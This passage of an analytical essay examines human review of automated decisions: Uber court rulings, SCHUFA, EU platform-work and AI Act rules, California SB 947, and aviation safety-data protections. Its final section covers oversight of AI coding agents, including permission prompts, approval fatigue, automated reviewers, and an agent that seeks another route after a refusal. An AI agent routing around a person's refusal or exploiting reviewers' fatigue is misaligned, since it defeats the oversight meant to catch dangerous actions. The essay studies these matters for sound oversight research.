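The appeal judges concluded that Uber had not shown its employees' review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act." Uber had not explained how the employees influenced the decisions or, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*, made clear what qualifications or knowledge they had. The employees worked in Kraków, and the judges saw no evidence that they had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers* notes that Uber also gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had talked to a driver after a temporary block before deciding whether to make it permanent.

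The fourth driver lost because Uber had held a personal interview before closing the account, which made it plausible that a person had really intervened. An interview can also improve the decision. Uber's systems sometimes flagged drivers for apparently taking detours to inflate fares. A reviewer who looked only at the route would see a detour, but in an interview the driver could explain that the police had closed the road.

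The rule that two employees must agree may protect drivers less than it seems to. Suppose each employee would spot half of the false accusations. If their mistakes are independent, at least one of them objects in 75% of those cases, and the driver keeps the account. If they read the same file and make the same mistakes, they still catch only 50%. In Skitka's flight simulations, adding a co-pilot did not reduce errors.

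Uber lost because it did not show that the review was more than symbolic. The ruling does not mean that the three drivers were innocent or that the reviewers approved every accusation. Uber might have done better with figures on how often the team cleared drivers whom the software had flagged. A team that rejected a third of the accusations would be hard to call symbolic, although that rate would not show whether it had cleared the right drivers. Companies therefore have a legal reason to keep override records, which makes it more important to control how managers use them.

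Uber disagreed with the ruling. It said that its decisions rested on human review, and that the case concerned only a few drivers deactivated between 2018 and 2020.

### The right to an explanation

The appeal court decided two related cases on the same day, about access to the data that Uber and its rival Ola held on their drivers. In 2021, the district court had already ordered Ola to explain the logic of a fully automated decision, which van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe as the first time a Dutch court had recognised such a right. The appeal judges went further and ordered both companies to explain several automated processes, including Uber's pricing and allocation of rides and Ola's "fraud probability scores" for drivers. The judges reasoned that Uber's pricing system makes a series of decisions that together determine a driver's income, even though a single fare may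 not matter much.

The companies had to disclose the factors they considered and roughly how much weight they gave each one. WageIndicator's *Ola / Drivers* says the information had to be complete enough for a driver to understand or challenge the decision. The judges accepted that trade secrets deserve some protection, but did not accept them as a reason to withhold everything.

But the judges limited this right to fully automated decisions. A company has to explain its software's logic if human review is merely symbolic, but not if its reviewers really decide, even if the software did most of the work leading up to the decision. The driver Uber interviewed therefore lost the claim for this information too. Metikoš criticises the limit, arguing that people may need an explanation just as much when an algorithm played a crucial supporting role. He prefers the broader reading that Austria's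 data protection authority adopted in 2020.

After the drivers won their case, a court found in October 2023 that Uber had failed to comply with the ruling and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day it did not comply, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

### The 2026 fine

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger fine, €824,990,000, on Uber over automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. The fine followed complaints from 171 drivers in France. CNIL, the French regulator, which cooperated in the investigation, says in *Automated decisions* (2026) that there was a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and in temporary or permanent deactivations for low customer ratings.

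Uber disputes part of this. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations, as Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also said that only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, a figure that leaves out drivers whom the software suspended for suspected fraud. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* says that Uber has stopped the violations and appealed the fine.

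Temporary suspensions show why the timing of a review matters. If software suspends a driver on Friday evening and an employee lifts the suspension on Monday, a person has reviewed the case, but the driver has lost a weekend's income. If the employee had to approve the suspension before it took effect, the driver could work through the weekend, but so could a driver who really was cheating passengers.

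### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held about her and asked it to erase some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but refused to reveal how it weighted her data and said that its clients made the decisions. In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the judges as saying that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". The judges wanted to prevent companies from getting around Article 22 by dividing the work. Otherwise SCHUFA would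 not have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

After this ruling, Article 22 can apply even when a person makes the final decision, depending on how closely that person follows the software. A very low override rate could therefore count against a company in court. Showing that lenders follow the scores because the scores are good would not be a complete defence, since Article 22 applies to accurate automated decisions too. It is less clear how the ruling applies to an employer whose managers accept recommendations from its own software. That employer can't claim not to know how the recommendation came about, so part of the court's reasoning would not apply.

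The European Commission has proposed a revision to Article 22. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, the revision would make the article weaker than a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise between member states left this change out.

### The Platform Work Directive

The Platform Work Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, 2024) covers companies that organise work through an app or website, such as ride-hailing and food delivery companies. Its rules on algorithmic management apply both to decisions that software makes alone and to those it supports, so a platform cannot avoid them by adding a nominal reviewer. Most of these rules cover self-employed people as well as employees.

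Article 10 requires platforms to evaluate how automated systems affect the people who work through them at least every two years, with the involvement of workers' representatives. If they find a high risk of discrimination, or find that a decision infringed someone's rights, they must take steps to prevent such decisions in the future, which may mean changing the software or no longer using it. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account.

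Article 10(2) requires enough people to carry out this oversight and evaluation, with the competence, training and authority to do the job, including the authority to override automated decisions. It also protects them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment "where they exercise their functions."

These requirements cover authority, competence and no penalty, three of the five conditions for real control. The requirement for enough staff should also help with a fourth, time. But Article 10 does not require reviewers to have any information beyond what the software shows them. A platform could train its reviewers, protect their jobs and still give them only the fraud score and the data behind it.

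Article 11 partly makes up for this by letting workers supply information themselves. They have a right to an explanation of any decision that software made or supported, which removes the limit that Metikoš criticised. They can discuss the facts with a contact person, who must have the competence, training and authority for the role. If the platform suspends their account or refuses to pay them, it must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect.

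Workers can then ask for a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks of the request. If the decision infringed their rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. The deadline for correcting a decision can therefore pass before the reply is due. If a driver asks for a review 10 days after the decision, the correction is due by day 14, but the reply is not due until day 24.

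Article 23 forbids platforms from dismissing people for exercising their rights under the directive. A worker who suspects this can demand written reasons for the dismissal. If the worker establishes facts that suggest retaliation, the platform generally has to prove it had another reason.

### Whom Article 10(2) protects

Three employees at a platform might override its software. One checks samples of its decisions for the evaluation done every two years, another decides whether to suspend drivers the software has flagged, and a third, the contact person, answers drivers' complaints. Article 10(2) clearly protects the first, because it refers to people with "the function of oversight and evaluation". The rules on suspensions and contact persons do not repeat the protection. A court could well decide that all three are doing oversight, since the employee who handles suspensions is probably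 the one who overrides most often. But a platform could argue the opposite, so national legislators would do well to name all three roles.

It may also be hard for reviewers to prove that a platform has punished them. Article 23 shifts the burden of proof for people who perform platform work, but not for office staff who review decisions about them. The directive also doesn't expressly stop a platform from counting how many suspensions each reviewer rejects. A reviewer who rejected many suspensions and then missed a promotion might be legally protected but unable to prove why she was passed over.

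Couriers who reject a recommendation have less protection. In a hypothetical case, a delivery app sends a courier along a fast road with no cycle lane. She takes a quieter street, arrives late, and her rating falls. She overrode the app, but Article 10(2) does not protect her because the platform has not put her in charge of oversight. Article 23 does not protect her either, because the directive does not give her a right to choose her route.

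She has some protection if the consequences get worse. If the platform wants to suspend her over her rating, a person has to make that decision, and she can demand written reasons and a review. If it punishes her for complaining, Article 22 of the directive (unrelated to Article 22 of the GDPR) protects her. If she counts as an employee, she could rely on a ban on using automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health and safety. But under these rules she would have to explain and defend her choice after the penalty, whereas the reviewer has a right not to be penalized at all.

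### Missed deadlines

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. By late November, only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft, and France's labour minister had acknowledged that France would be late. On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". The Brussels Times reported the statement but gave no newer count.

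The delay leaves many reviewers without the protection. The GDPR applies directly throughout the EU, but a directive generally binds private companies only through national law. If a platform in Germany disciplined a reviewer for reinstating a driver, the reviewer could not rely on Article 10(2) alone to sue it. The Commission can take late governments to court, where they risk fines. Human Rights Watch suggests that some governments may be waiting in the hope that the EU will weaken the directive, since employers' groups have already asked for changes to parts of it.

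### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers many more workplaces. Its strictest rules for systems that remain legal apply to "high-risk" uses, which include hiring, promotion and dismissal, credit scoring, and dispatching ambulances. Article 14 tells providers, the companies that develop these systems or put them on the market, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person doing so must be able to:

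- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, since the students whom Skitka taught about it still followed many wrong instructions.

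The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example from their faces on camera. With some exceptions for police and border authorities, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately. Separate verification matters because, as with Uber's reviewers, a second person adds little if she makes the same mistakes as the first.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also keep any automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

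The Act does not expressly forbid employers from punishing an overseer for an override. A regulator could argue that an overseer who would lose her job for rejecting a recommendation lacks the "authority" that Article 26 requires. The employer might then be fined, but that would not get her job back. The Act also extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it. If the ambulance dispatcher reported that her employer had given her no real authority to reject proposals, those protections could cover the report but not her decision to send crew B.

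The logs may also record who rejected which recommendation, and the Act does not bar managers from using them in a performance review. The GDPR may limit this, because it requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and not use it in ways incompatible with those purposes. An employer that kept logs only to monitor safety could have trouble justifying their use in a disciplinary hearing. But it might avoid the problem by listing staff evaluation as a purpose from the start.

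None of the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems applies yet. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May to postpone them, as SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reported. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first is for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as employment and credit, and the second is for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as many medical devices.

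### California's SB 947

The California Hospital Association records that Governor Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, the same day he vetoed the bill to protect clinicians who override automated recommendations. SB 947 protects workers when software recommends that their employer discipline or dismiss them. Newsom had vetoed a similar bill, SB 7, in 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026).

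According to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on software to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies "primarily" on software, a person has to corroborate the decision using the data behind the output or other relevant information, such as managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and witness interviews. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not rely on it.

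That last rule gives reviewers power, but its value depends on which evidence they use. Suppose software recommends dismissing a warehouse worker because she handled 30% fewer items than her colleagues. If the reviewer checks the scanner data the software used, he will find the same low figure and may think this confirms the recommendation. If he interviews one of her colleagues, he may learn that the worker's conveyor belt kept breaking down.

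Earlier versions of the bill seem to have required more. An analysis published by the California Legislature describes a version in which the reviewer had to conduct "an independent investigation". When Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, introduced it, *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) also promised "independent verification". By the time the bill passed, his office's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) mentioned only "verification". If CDF Labor Law's summary is right that the data behind the output can be enough, an employer may be able to comply without any independent information.

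The word "primarily" is also a problem, because an employer that gave the software's output slightly less weight than a manager's opinion might not have to corroborate anything, even if the manager formed that opinion after seeing the output. In the SCHUFA case, judges looked at what usually happened after a low score. A Californian official could do the same, for example by checking how often managers kept employees the software had recommended dismissing.

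Workers also learn about the software late, when the employer informs them of the decision. The employer has to tell them then that it relied primarily on software and that a person corroborated the output. They can then ask for a description of the data about them that the software used. The warehouse worker might therefore get her first chance to mention the conveyor belt after she has lost her job, whereas the Amsterdam judges put weight on whether Uber had heard drivers beforehand.

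The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review costs $200 of a manager's time, the penalty alone makes complying cheaper only if the chance of being caught is above 40%. But the Labor Commissioner can also order an employer to take a worker back, which may be a stronger deterrent.

A manager who refuses to corroborate a recommendation may need protection too. The ban on retaliation that CDF Labor Law describes covers people who exercise their rights under the law, but it is unclear whether this includes reviewers. California's general whistleblower law may help, because it protects employees who refuse to take part in something illegal. A reviewer could rely on it if her employer ordered her to sign off on a recommendation she could not corroborate. It would be less useful if her employer gave the next review to someone more willing to approve recommendations.

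### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

All of these laws assume that a suitable person can catch the software's mistakes. Ben Green disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 such policies and argued that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect. He argued that people defer to bad recommendations and often make decisions worse when they override.

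Green concludes from this that oversight rules can do harm. A government agency that wants to use a flawed algorithm can point to the official who has the final say, and critics may then accept a system they would otherwise have stopped. If something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can blame the official. This is similar to Elish's moral crumple zone, except that Green's concern begins earlier, when the promise of oversight helps get the system approved.

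Green would therefore require an agency, before using an algorithm, to justify doing so and provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan.

The experiments support much of his argument. The Joint Research Centre, for example, found that professionals who could ignore a discriminatory model still made discriminatory choices. But most of the experiments show how people performed under particular conditions, not how they could perform under better ones. Workers in Allegheny County were more likely to override risk labels that were wrong, probably because they could look up a family's history themselves and their supervisors would approve overrides. Supporters of oversight can reply that it works when reviewers have enough authority, time and independent evidence, and that the law should require these instead of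 abandoning human review.

The Uber case also complicates the claim that oversight rules legitimise bad systems. Uber used its reviewers to defend its decisions, and the district court accepted the defence, but the appeal judges used the same rule to reject it. Their ruling came three to five years after Uber deactivated the drivers, who had the support of a union and a campaign group. A right this hard to enforce may still falsely reassure drivers who never go to court.

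Reviewers may be worth having even if they don't reduce errors. A driver accused of fraud may reasonably want to explain herself to someone who can change the decision. This reason is weaker when the person affected never meets the reviewer, as with most credit scores.

Both sides have reason to support testing reviewers. A platform could mix some false fraud accusations into its reviewers' cases and count how many they reject, without letting those cases affect real drivers. None of these laws expressly requires such a test. The evaluation that the Platform Work Directive requires every two years comes closest, because it must examine the effects of individual decisions. But a platform could complete it without measuring how many errors its reviewers catch.

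Green's approach and the European rules differ on what should happen if reviewers fail the test even with proper training, time and evidence. Under Green's approach, an agency could not rely on the reviewers to make the algorithm acceptable. The European rules are less definite. A regulator might argue that a high-risk system is illegal if nobody can oversee it effectively, but an employer could reply that it had appointed competent people and given them the authority to override, as Article 26 requires.

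## How aviation limits the disciplinary use of safety data

The AI Act requires logs that managers could use against staff who override recommendations. Airlines have dealt with a similar conflict since the 1990s. Aircraft record in great detail what their crews do, and safety staff can use the recordings to find dangerous habits before they cause an accident. Pilots worried that airlines and the government would use the same recordings to punish them. In the United States, airlines, pilots' associations and the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), settled on a compromise in which the airline collects the data but very few people can connect it with a pilot's name.

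### From the aircraft to the airline's managers

Flight data monitoring is voluntary for American airlines, which call it "flight operational quality assurance". The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004) describes one way to run a programme. Sensors measure how the aircraft is flying, usually once a second, and a quick access recorder stores the results. Some of these recorders store more than 2,000 kinds of measurement. They are separate from the crash-resistant recorder that investigators look for after an accident. The airline regularly sends the data to an office that is usually part of its safety department.

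Software in that office looks for "events", in which an aircraft went beyond a limit the airline set, such as by descending faster than 1,000 feet per minute on approach. Analysts then check whether each event was real. For example, an aircraft that moved across to a parallel runway may seem to have strayed off course even though its crew was flying as planned. The software also takes some measurements on every flight so that analysts can compare the events with normal flying.

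Early in this process, the office hides anything that could identify the crew. A monitoring team of airline and pilot representatives reviews the events. If the team needs to know more about an event, it asks the gatekeeper, who is typically a working captain chosen by the pilots' association. The gatekeeper can link the data to a crew for a limited time and is normally the person who contacts them. Nobody may follow up with an individual pilot unless the gatekeeper agrees.

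AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, describes these conversations as a teaching tool. The gatekeeper may use radar and voice recordings to work out what happened, and may find that the crew missed or misunderstood a radio call. Afterwards, the programme's staff discard the data that identifies the crew. The pilots do not have to take extra training, and nothing goes into their permanent files.

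Managers see trends instead. An analyst might compare how fast each type of aircraft descends below 2,000 feet at each airport. If every type descends too fast at one airport, the cause may be how controllers bring aircraft in. If only one type does, the airline can look at its procedures for that type. The FAA's guidance says that such aggregate data has been more useful for finding the causes of systemic problems than detailed data from a single flight.

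### What the regulator may not do

The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001) explains that under a federal regulation, 14 CFR 13.401, the agency will not use data from an approved programme in enforcement action against the airline or its employees, "except for criminal or deliberate acts."

To get this protection, an airline must have an approved plan for collecting data, correcting the problems it finds, and reporting trends and corrections to the FAA. The airline cannot use the programme to hide a danger indefinitely, because the FAA can withdraw approval if a problem is not corrected, and the airline then loses protection for any data it collects afterwards.

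The FAA may still act on evidence from other sources. If the safety data shows that crews often descend too fast at one airport, the agency can send inspectors there and penalise violations the inspectors see.

A July 2000 draft of the rule barred only "punitive" enforcement and would have let the FAA use the data for "remedial" enforcement. Most commenters objected strongly, and the FAA dropped the distinction. An employer who promises not to discipline people for overrides, but reserves the right to order retraining, could expect a similar objection.

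### What airlines and unions agree between themselves

Section 13.401 binds the FAA, not the airline, so an airline that dismissed a pilot because of flight data would not break it. The pilot's protection from the airline comes from the programme's design and any agreement with the pilots' association, including the removal of names and the need for the gatekeeper's consent.

This protection can be weaker at an airline without a union. Under the FAA's guidance, the pilots' association chooses the gatekeeper only "if applicable", so an airline without one might choose the gatekeeper itself. Even with a union, the arrangement relies on people keeping their word. AOPA calls it an "honor system" but says it works.

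### Voluntary safety reports

A flight recorder can show that an aircraft descended too fast, but not that the captain was tired or misread a chart. Airlines and regulators need crews to tell them such things, and crews are unlikely to do so if reporting them could end their careers.

In one American programme, people send their reports to NASA, which does not regulate pilots. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, the FAA will not use these reports, or information derived from them, in enforcement action unless they concern accidents or criminal offences, which the programme excludes.

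Under a second scheme, the Aviation Safety Action Program, employees report to a committee that normally has one member each from the airline, the employees' union and the FAA. The committee generally accepts prompt reports of unintentional mistakes and looks for ways to prevent them from recurring. It excludes reports that seem to involve crime, drugs, alcohol, deliberate falsification or an intentional disregard for safety. Through the union's member, the reporter's side has a say in whether the protection applies.

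### Just culture in European law

European Union law also restricts employers. *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires pilots, air traffic controllers, engineers and others to report within 72 hours any occurrence that may pose a significant risk to safety. Because people may have to report their own mistakes, Article 16 forbids employers from treating staff or contractors worse because of what a report contains, whether they wrote it or are mentioned in it.

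The regulation bases this on "just culture", in which organisations do not punish front-line staff for actions, omissions or decisions that are in keeping with their experience and training. Gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are still not tolerated.

Article 16 has two exceptions. The first is wilful misconduct. The second, which corresponds roughly to gross negligence, applies only when there was both a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" and a profound failure to take the care that was evidently required. The conduct must also have caused foreseeable damage or seriously compromised safety.

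Employers must consult staff representatives and adopt internal rules to apply these principles. An employer may share names outside the small group handling reports only when an investigation absolutely requires it. Staff can complain to a national body if their employer breaks the rules. However, the ban on treating reporters worse applies only when the employer acts on information the reporter supplied, so an airline that learned of the same mistake from a passenger's video could argue that it was free to act.

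### Does protection improve reporting or safety?

The clearest American evidence is about participation. In 2001, 12 operators, nearly all of them major airlines, had flight data programmes. By 2026, 57 had one and four more were awaiting approval, according to the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) Program*. Before the rule, airlines and pilots' associations had said they would stop taking part unless the FAA wrote the protection into its regulations, so the rule plausibly contributed to this growth.

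But nobody observed what would have happened without the rule. Moving data off an aircraft has become easier since 2004, when the FAA described wireless transfer as an emerging technology. The agency also expected lower costs to attract airlines. Its newer count may include kinds of operator that the older one left out. The first 12 programmes started before the rule existed, although their airlines may have been relying on it being adopted.

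The evidence on safety is weaker. An FAA demonstration study begun in 1995 found that flight data gave airlines objective information they could not get elsewhere. This supports collecting the data, but does not show that protecting pilots made flying safer. AOPA credits the programmes with "huge strides in safety" without giving figures. In Europe, the rate of fatal accidents stayed fairly constant in the decade before the 2014 regulation, despite a 2003 directive on reporting. Fatal accidents are so rare, though, that safety could easily have improved without a clear change in this rate.

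The number of reports is not a good measure of safety either. Suppose an airline has 1,000 dangerous occurrences in a year and its staff report 20% of them. The next year there are only 800, but staff trust the system more and report 40%. The airline receives 320 reports instead of 200, although it has become safer. An airline could use its flight recorders to count serious events and calculate what share of them crews also reported. That share should rise if protection makes crews more willing to report.

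### Courts, small crews and gross negligence

Data kept from regulators and managers may still reach a court. The FAA protects programme data from freedom-of-information requests, but that alone does not stop a judge from ordering an airline to hand over its own copy. AVweb's *FOQA* lists disclosure in civil lawsuits among the early worries about these programmes. The European regulation leaves civil claims to national law and does not override national criminal law, though governments may extend its protection to civil and criminal cases. A victim's lawyer could therefore use a pilot's report in a lawsuit even if the pilot's employer could not use it to dismiss her.

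Removing names may also fail to hide who was involved. Suppose an airline bases one aircraft and four pilots on an island. If a nameless report described a hard landing there on Tuesday morning, anyone with the roster could tell who was flying. European law calls information "disidentified" when names and addresses have been removed, and anonymised when any other detail that could reveal a person's identity has been removed too. The regulation requires only disidentification inside the airline. American programmes also remove the flight and date, but the average descent rate at the island's airport would still describe only those four pilots.

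Gross negligence is open to dispute because the employer usually makes the first judgement. In a hypothetical case, a captain gets an automated warning that his aircraft is too close to the ground. He can see the runway, decides the warning is false and continues. The landing damages the aircraft. His airline says he ignored an obvious risk. His union says the risk was not obvious to someone who could see the runway, and that his training allowed him to rely on what he saw. Article 16 allows both arguments, and the damage may make the risk seem more obvious than it was in the cockpit.

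### The UPS contract

A union contract can limit discipline without any special law. Hadero and Ott (2023) reported in *UPS drivers are rolling in dough as union spikes the ball* that Teamsters union members had ratified an agreement with the delivery company UPS in August 2023. The agreement restricts the use of vehicle tracking data until July 2028. UPS drivers get their routes from software, so the tracking data can show when a driver has departed from one.

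The Teamsters' *National Master United Parcel Service Agreement* (2023) bars UPS from disciplining an employee based solely on information from GPS or similar systems that track employees' movements. Before dismissing someone, UPS must confirm the violation through direct observation or other evidence. UPS may not have inward-facing cameras in its vehicles or use forward-facing ones for discipline.

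The contract makes an exception for dishonesty, which it defines as an intentional act or omission meant to defraud the company. A driver is not dishonest just because she remembers her day differently from the GPS record. The Teamsters' *UPS National Master TA Highlights* (2023) told members that the new language prevents "any discipline based solely on technology", but did not mention this exception. Teamsters for a Democratic Union, a dissident group in the union, had criticised a similar exception in *Technology Harassment and "Dishonesty"* (2013), warning that UPS could still dismiss someone on tracking data alone by accusing them of dishonesty.

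The UPS clause begins by banning all discipline based solely on tracking data. Under a later sentence, UPS may not issue a warning notice based solely on that data unless it has first counselled the employee about an identical violation, which seems to allow a notice for a repeat violation. An arbitrator might have to decide which sentence prevails.

The contract also does little for a driver who rejects a route for a good reason, because the clause limits how UPS may prove that she left the route but does not protect her decision to leave it. If she leaves because a street is closed, UPS cannot discipline her from the GPS record alone, but a supervisor who saw her van two streets away could confirm that she was off the route.

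### What carries over to override records

The same problem would arise with override records. Requiring corroboration helps when tracking data may be wrong, but people usually dispute whether a nurse should have rejected an alert, not whether she did. Corroborating the record would not help settle that.

The exceptions would need rewriting too. The FAA's exception for "deliberate acts" still leaves protection for a pilot who drifts above a speed limit without noticing, but an override is normally deliberate. An employer that copied that wording might protect almost nobody. The table applies the three exceptions to a nurse who rejects a correct sepsis alert, assuming in each case that the rule covered override records.

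| What the nurse did | FAA: "criminal or deliberate acts" | EU: wilful misconduct or gross negligence | UPS: intent to defraud the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examined the patient and made an honest mistake | Unprotected if "deliberate" covers any intended act | Protected | No discipline based solely on the log |
| Rejected the alert without looking, and the patient came to harm | Unprotected on the same reading | Probably unprotected | No discipline based solely on the log |
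| Rejected it and falsely recorded that she had examined him | Unprotected | Probably unprotected | Probably unprotected |

The European wording fits overrides best because its test is how seriously someone fell short, and a considered decision can deserve protection under it.

Hospitals could copy the division of work more directly. A safety office could look for patterns in overrides, and a gatekeeper chosen by the nurses could ask one of them about an alert without telling her manager. If nurses throughout an oncology department keep rejecting the same alert, the hospital can examine the software without knowing their names. It would also need to look at the alerts they accepted, just as airlines take measurements on every flight.

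The number of overrides would make it hard for a gatekeeper to review each one. The ward in the earlier sepsis example rejected about 800 alerts a year, so 20 such wards would reject about 16,000. At 15 minutes each, the reviews would take 4,000 hours a year, or roughly two full-time jobs. Reviewing a random sample would be more practical. The gatekeeper would also need clinical knowledge, because an override log has no equivalent of the 1,000-feet-per-minute limit that lets software pick out the flights worth examining.

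Removing names is harder as well. Many wards have so few staff that a manager can guess who was involved, which is why the federal bill on overrides also restricts sharing data about small groups. More importantly, an override concerns a particular patient or customer. Passengers rarely ask why their aircraft descended quickly, but a patient may ask why a nurse rejected a warning about him, and the physician on the next shift may need to know. So the hospital has to keep the reason in his chart, with the nurse's name, even if its safety office works from a copy without names.

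Pilots also had bargaining power that many operators lack. Flight data programmes were voluntary and the FAA wanted them to continue, so it had reason to take the threat to withdraw seriously. A hospital can usually log every rejected alert without asking its nurses, so the nurses have no data to withhold and would have to get similar protection through legislation or a union contract.

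## People who approve the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out a series of actions with software tools, such as editing files or running commands. Many agents ask a person's permission as they go. When a software developer works with such an agent, the developer is the operator, each proposed action is a recommendation, and refusing an action is an override. The developer might have to answer 800 requests in a week, while the ward in the earlier example rejected about 800 alerts in a year. Most of the figures on how people respond come from companies measuring their own products.

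### What a permission prompt shows

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. In Manual mode, it stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. It can usually read files without asking. A typical prompt in Anthropic's documentation has a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command (`npm test`) and up to four options.

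| Option | What it does |
|---|---|
| Yes | Runs the command once |
| Yes, and don't ask again | Runs it and pre-approves similar commands in future sessions on the same project |
| Yes, and switch to auto mode | Runs it and lets a second AI model review later actions |
| No | Stops the agent, unless the developer adds a comment, in which case the agent takes the comment into account and keeps working |

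Pre-approval of file edits lasts only until the session ends. A developer can also interrupt the agent at any time, without waiting for a prompt.

A developer's refusal applies to one action, so an agent that keeps working may look for another way to reach the same goal. That is useful if she objected only to the method, but if she objected to the goal, she has to say so. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends that tools let people reject either a single action or a whole approach.

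OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox that limits the files it can change and its access to the network. OpenAI explains that in one common setting, Codex asks for approval only when it needs to go beyond those limits. The user can approve the action once or, as OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes, approve that type of action for the session. Approval rates for the two products are hard to compare because their users answer different kinds of request.

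### How often people approve

Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. The difference is not good evidence that people became less careful, because neither article gives the number of users or prompts behind its figure, and the agent may have proposed fewer bad actions.

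Independent research relies on what people say they do. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. In a smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. Both studies used volunteers, and people may not like to admit that they approve requests without reading them.

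### What a 97% approval rate could mean

The most favourable explanation for a very high approval rate is that nearly all the proposed actions are fine. OpenAI's experience with automated review gives this some support. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate AI agent that can replace the user in reviewing actions that cross the sandbox boundary. OpenAI says that this reviewer approves about 99% of them. Software does not get bored, so boredom is not the only possible cause of such a high rate.

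The approval rate also barely reflects how a developer handles the rare prompts that matter most. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, two developers who treat all other prompts alike will have approval rates only a tenth of a percentage point apart, even if one refuses every dangerous prompt and the other approves them all.

Anthropic therefore tested directly how people respond to dangerous prompts. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which it would not run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

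The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention because they have already approved so much. Part of the drop could also come from differences between testers, if those who clicked through quickly were more likely to have seen 50 prompts before the dangerous one appeared.

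The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published when it made auto mode the default. But the large sample and wide gap are fairly strong evidence that a prompt alone does not make people check, though the catch rate in ordinary work could be well above 13.6%.

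Users are more willing to reject other proposals. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval before it starts editing. They may find a plan easier to judge than a command, or care more about it. But rejecting a plan is also how users ask for changes to it, so many of these rejections probably express a preference rather than a safety concern.

The 97% figure also excludes every action for which users had turned off prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule pre-approving some shell commands. If they pre-approved mostly safe commands, the remaining prompts would be for riskier actions on average, and a careful user's approval rate should fall.

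### Why experienced users may interrupt more

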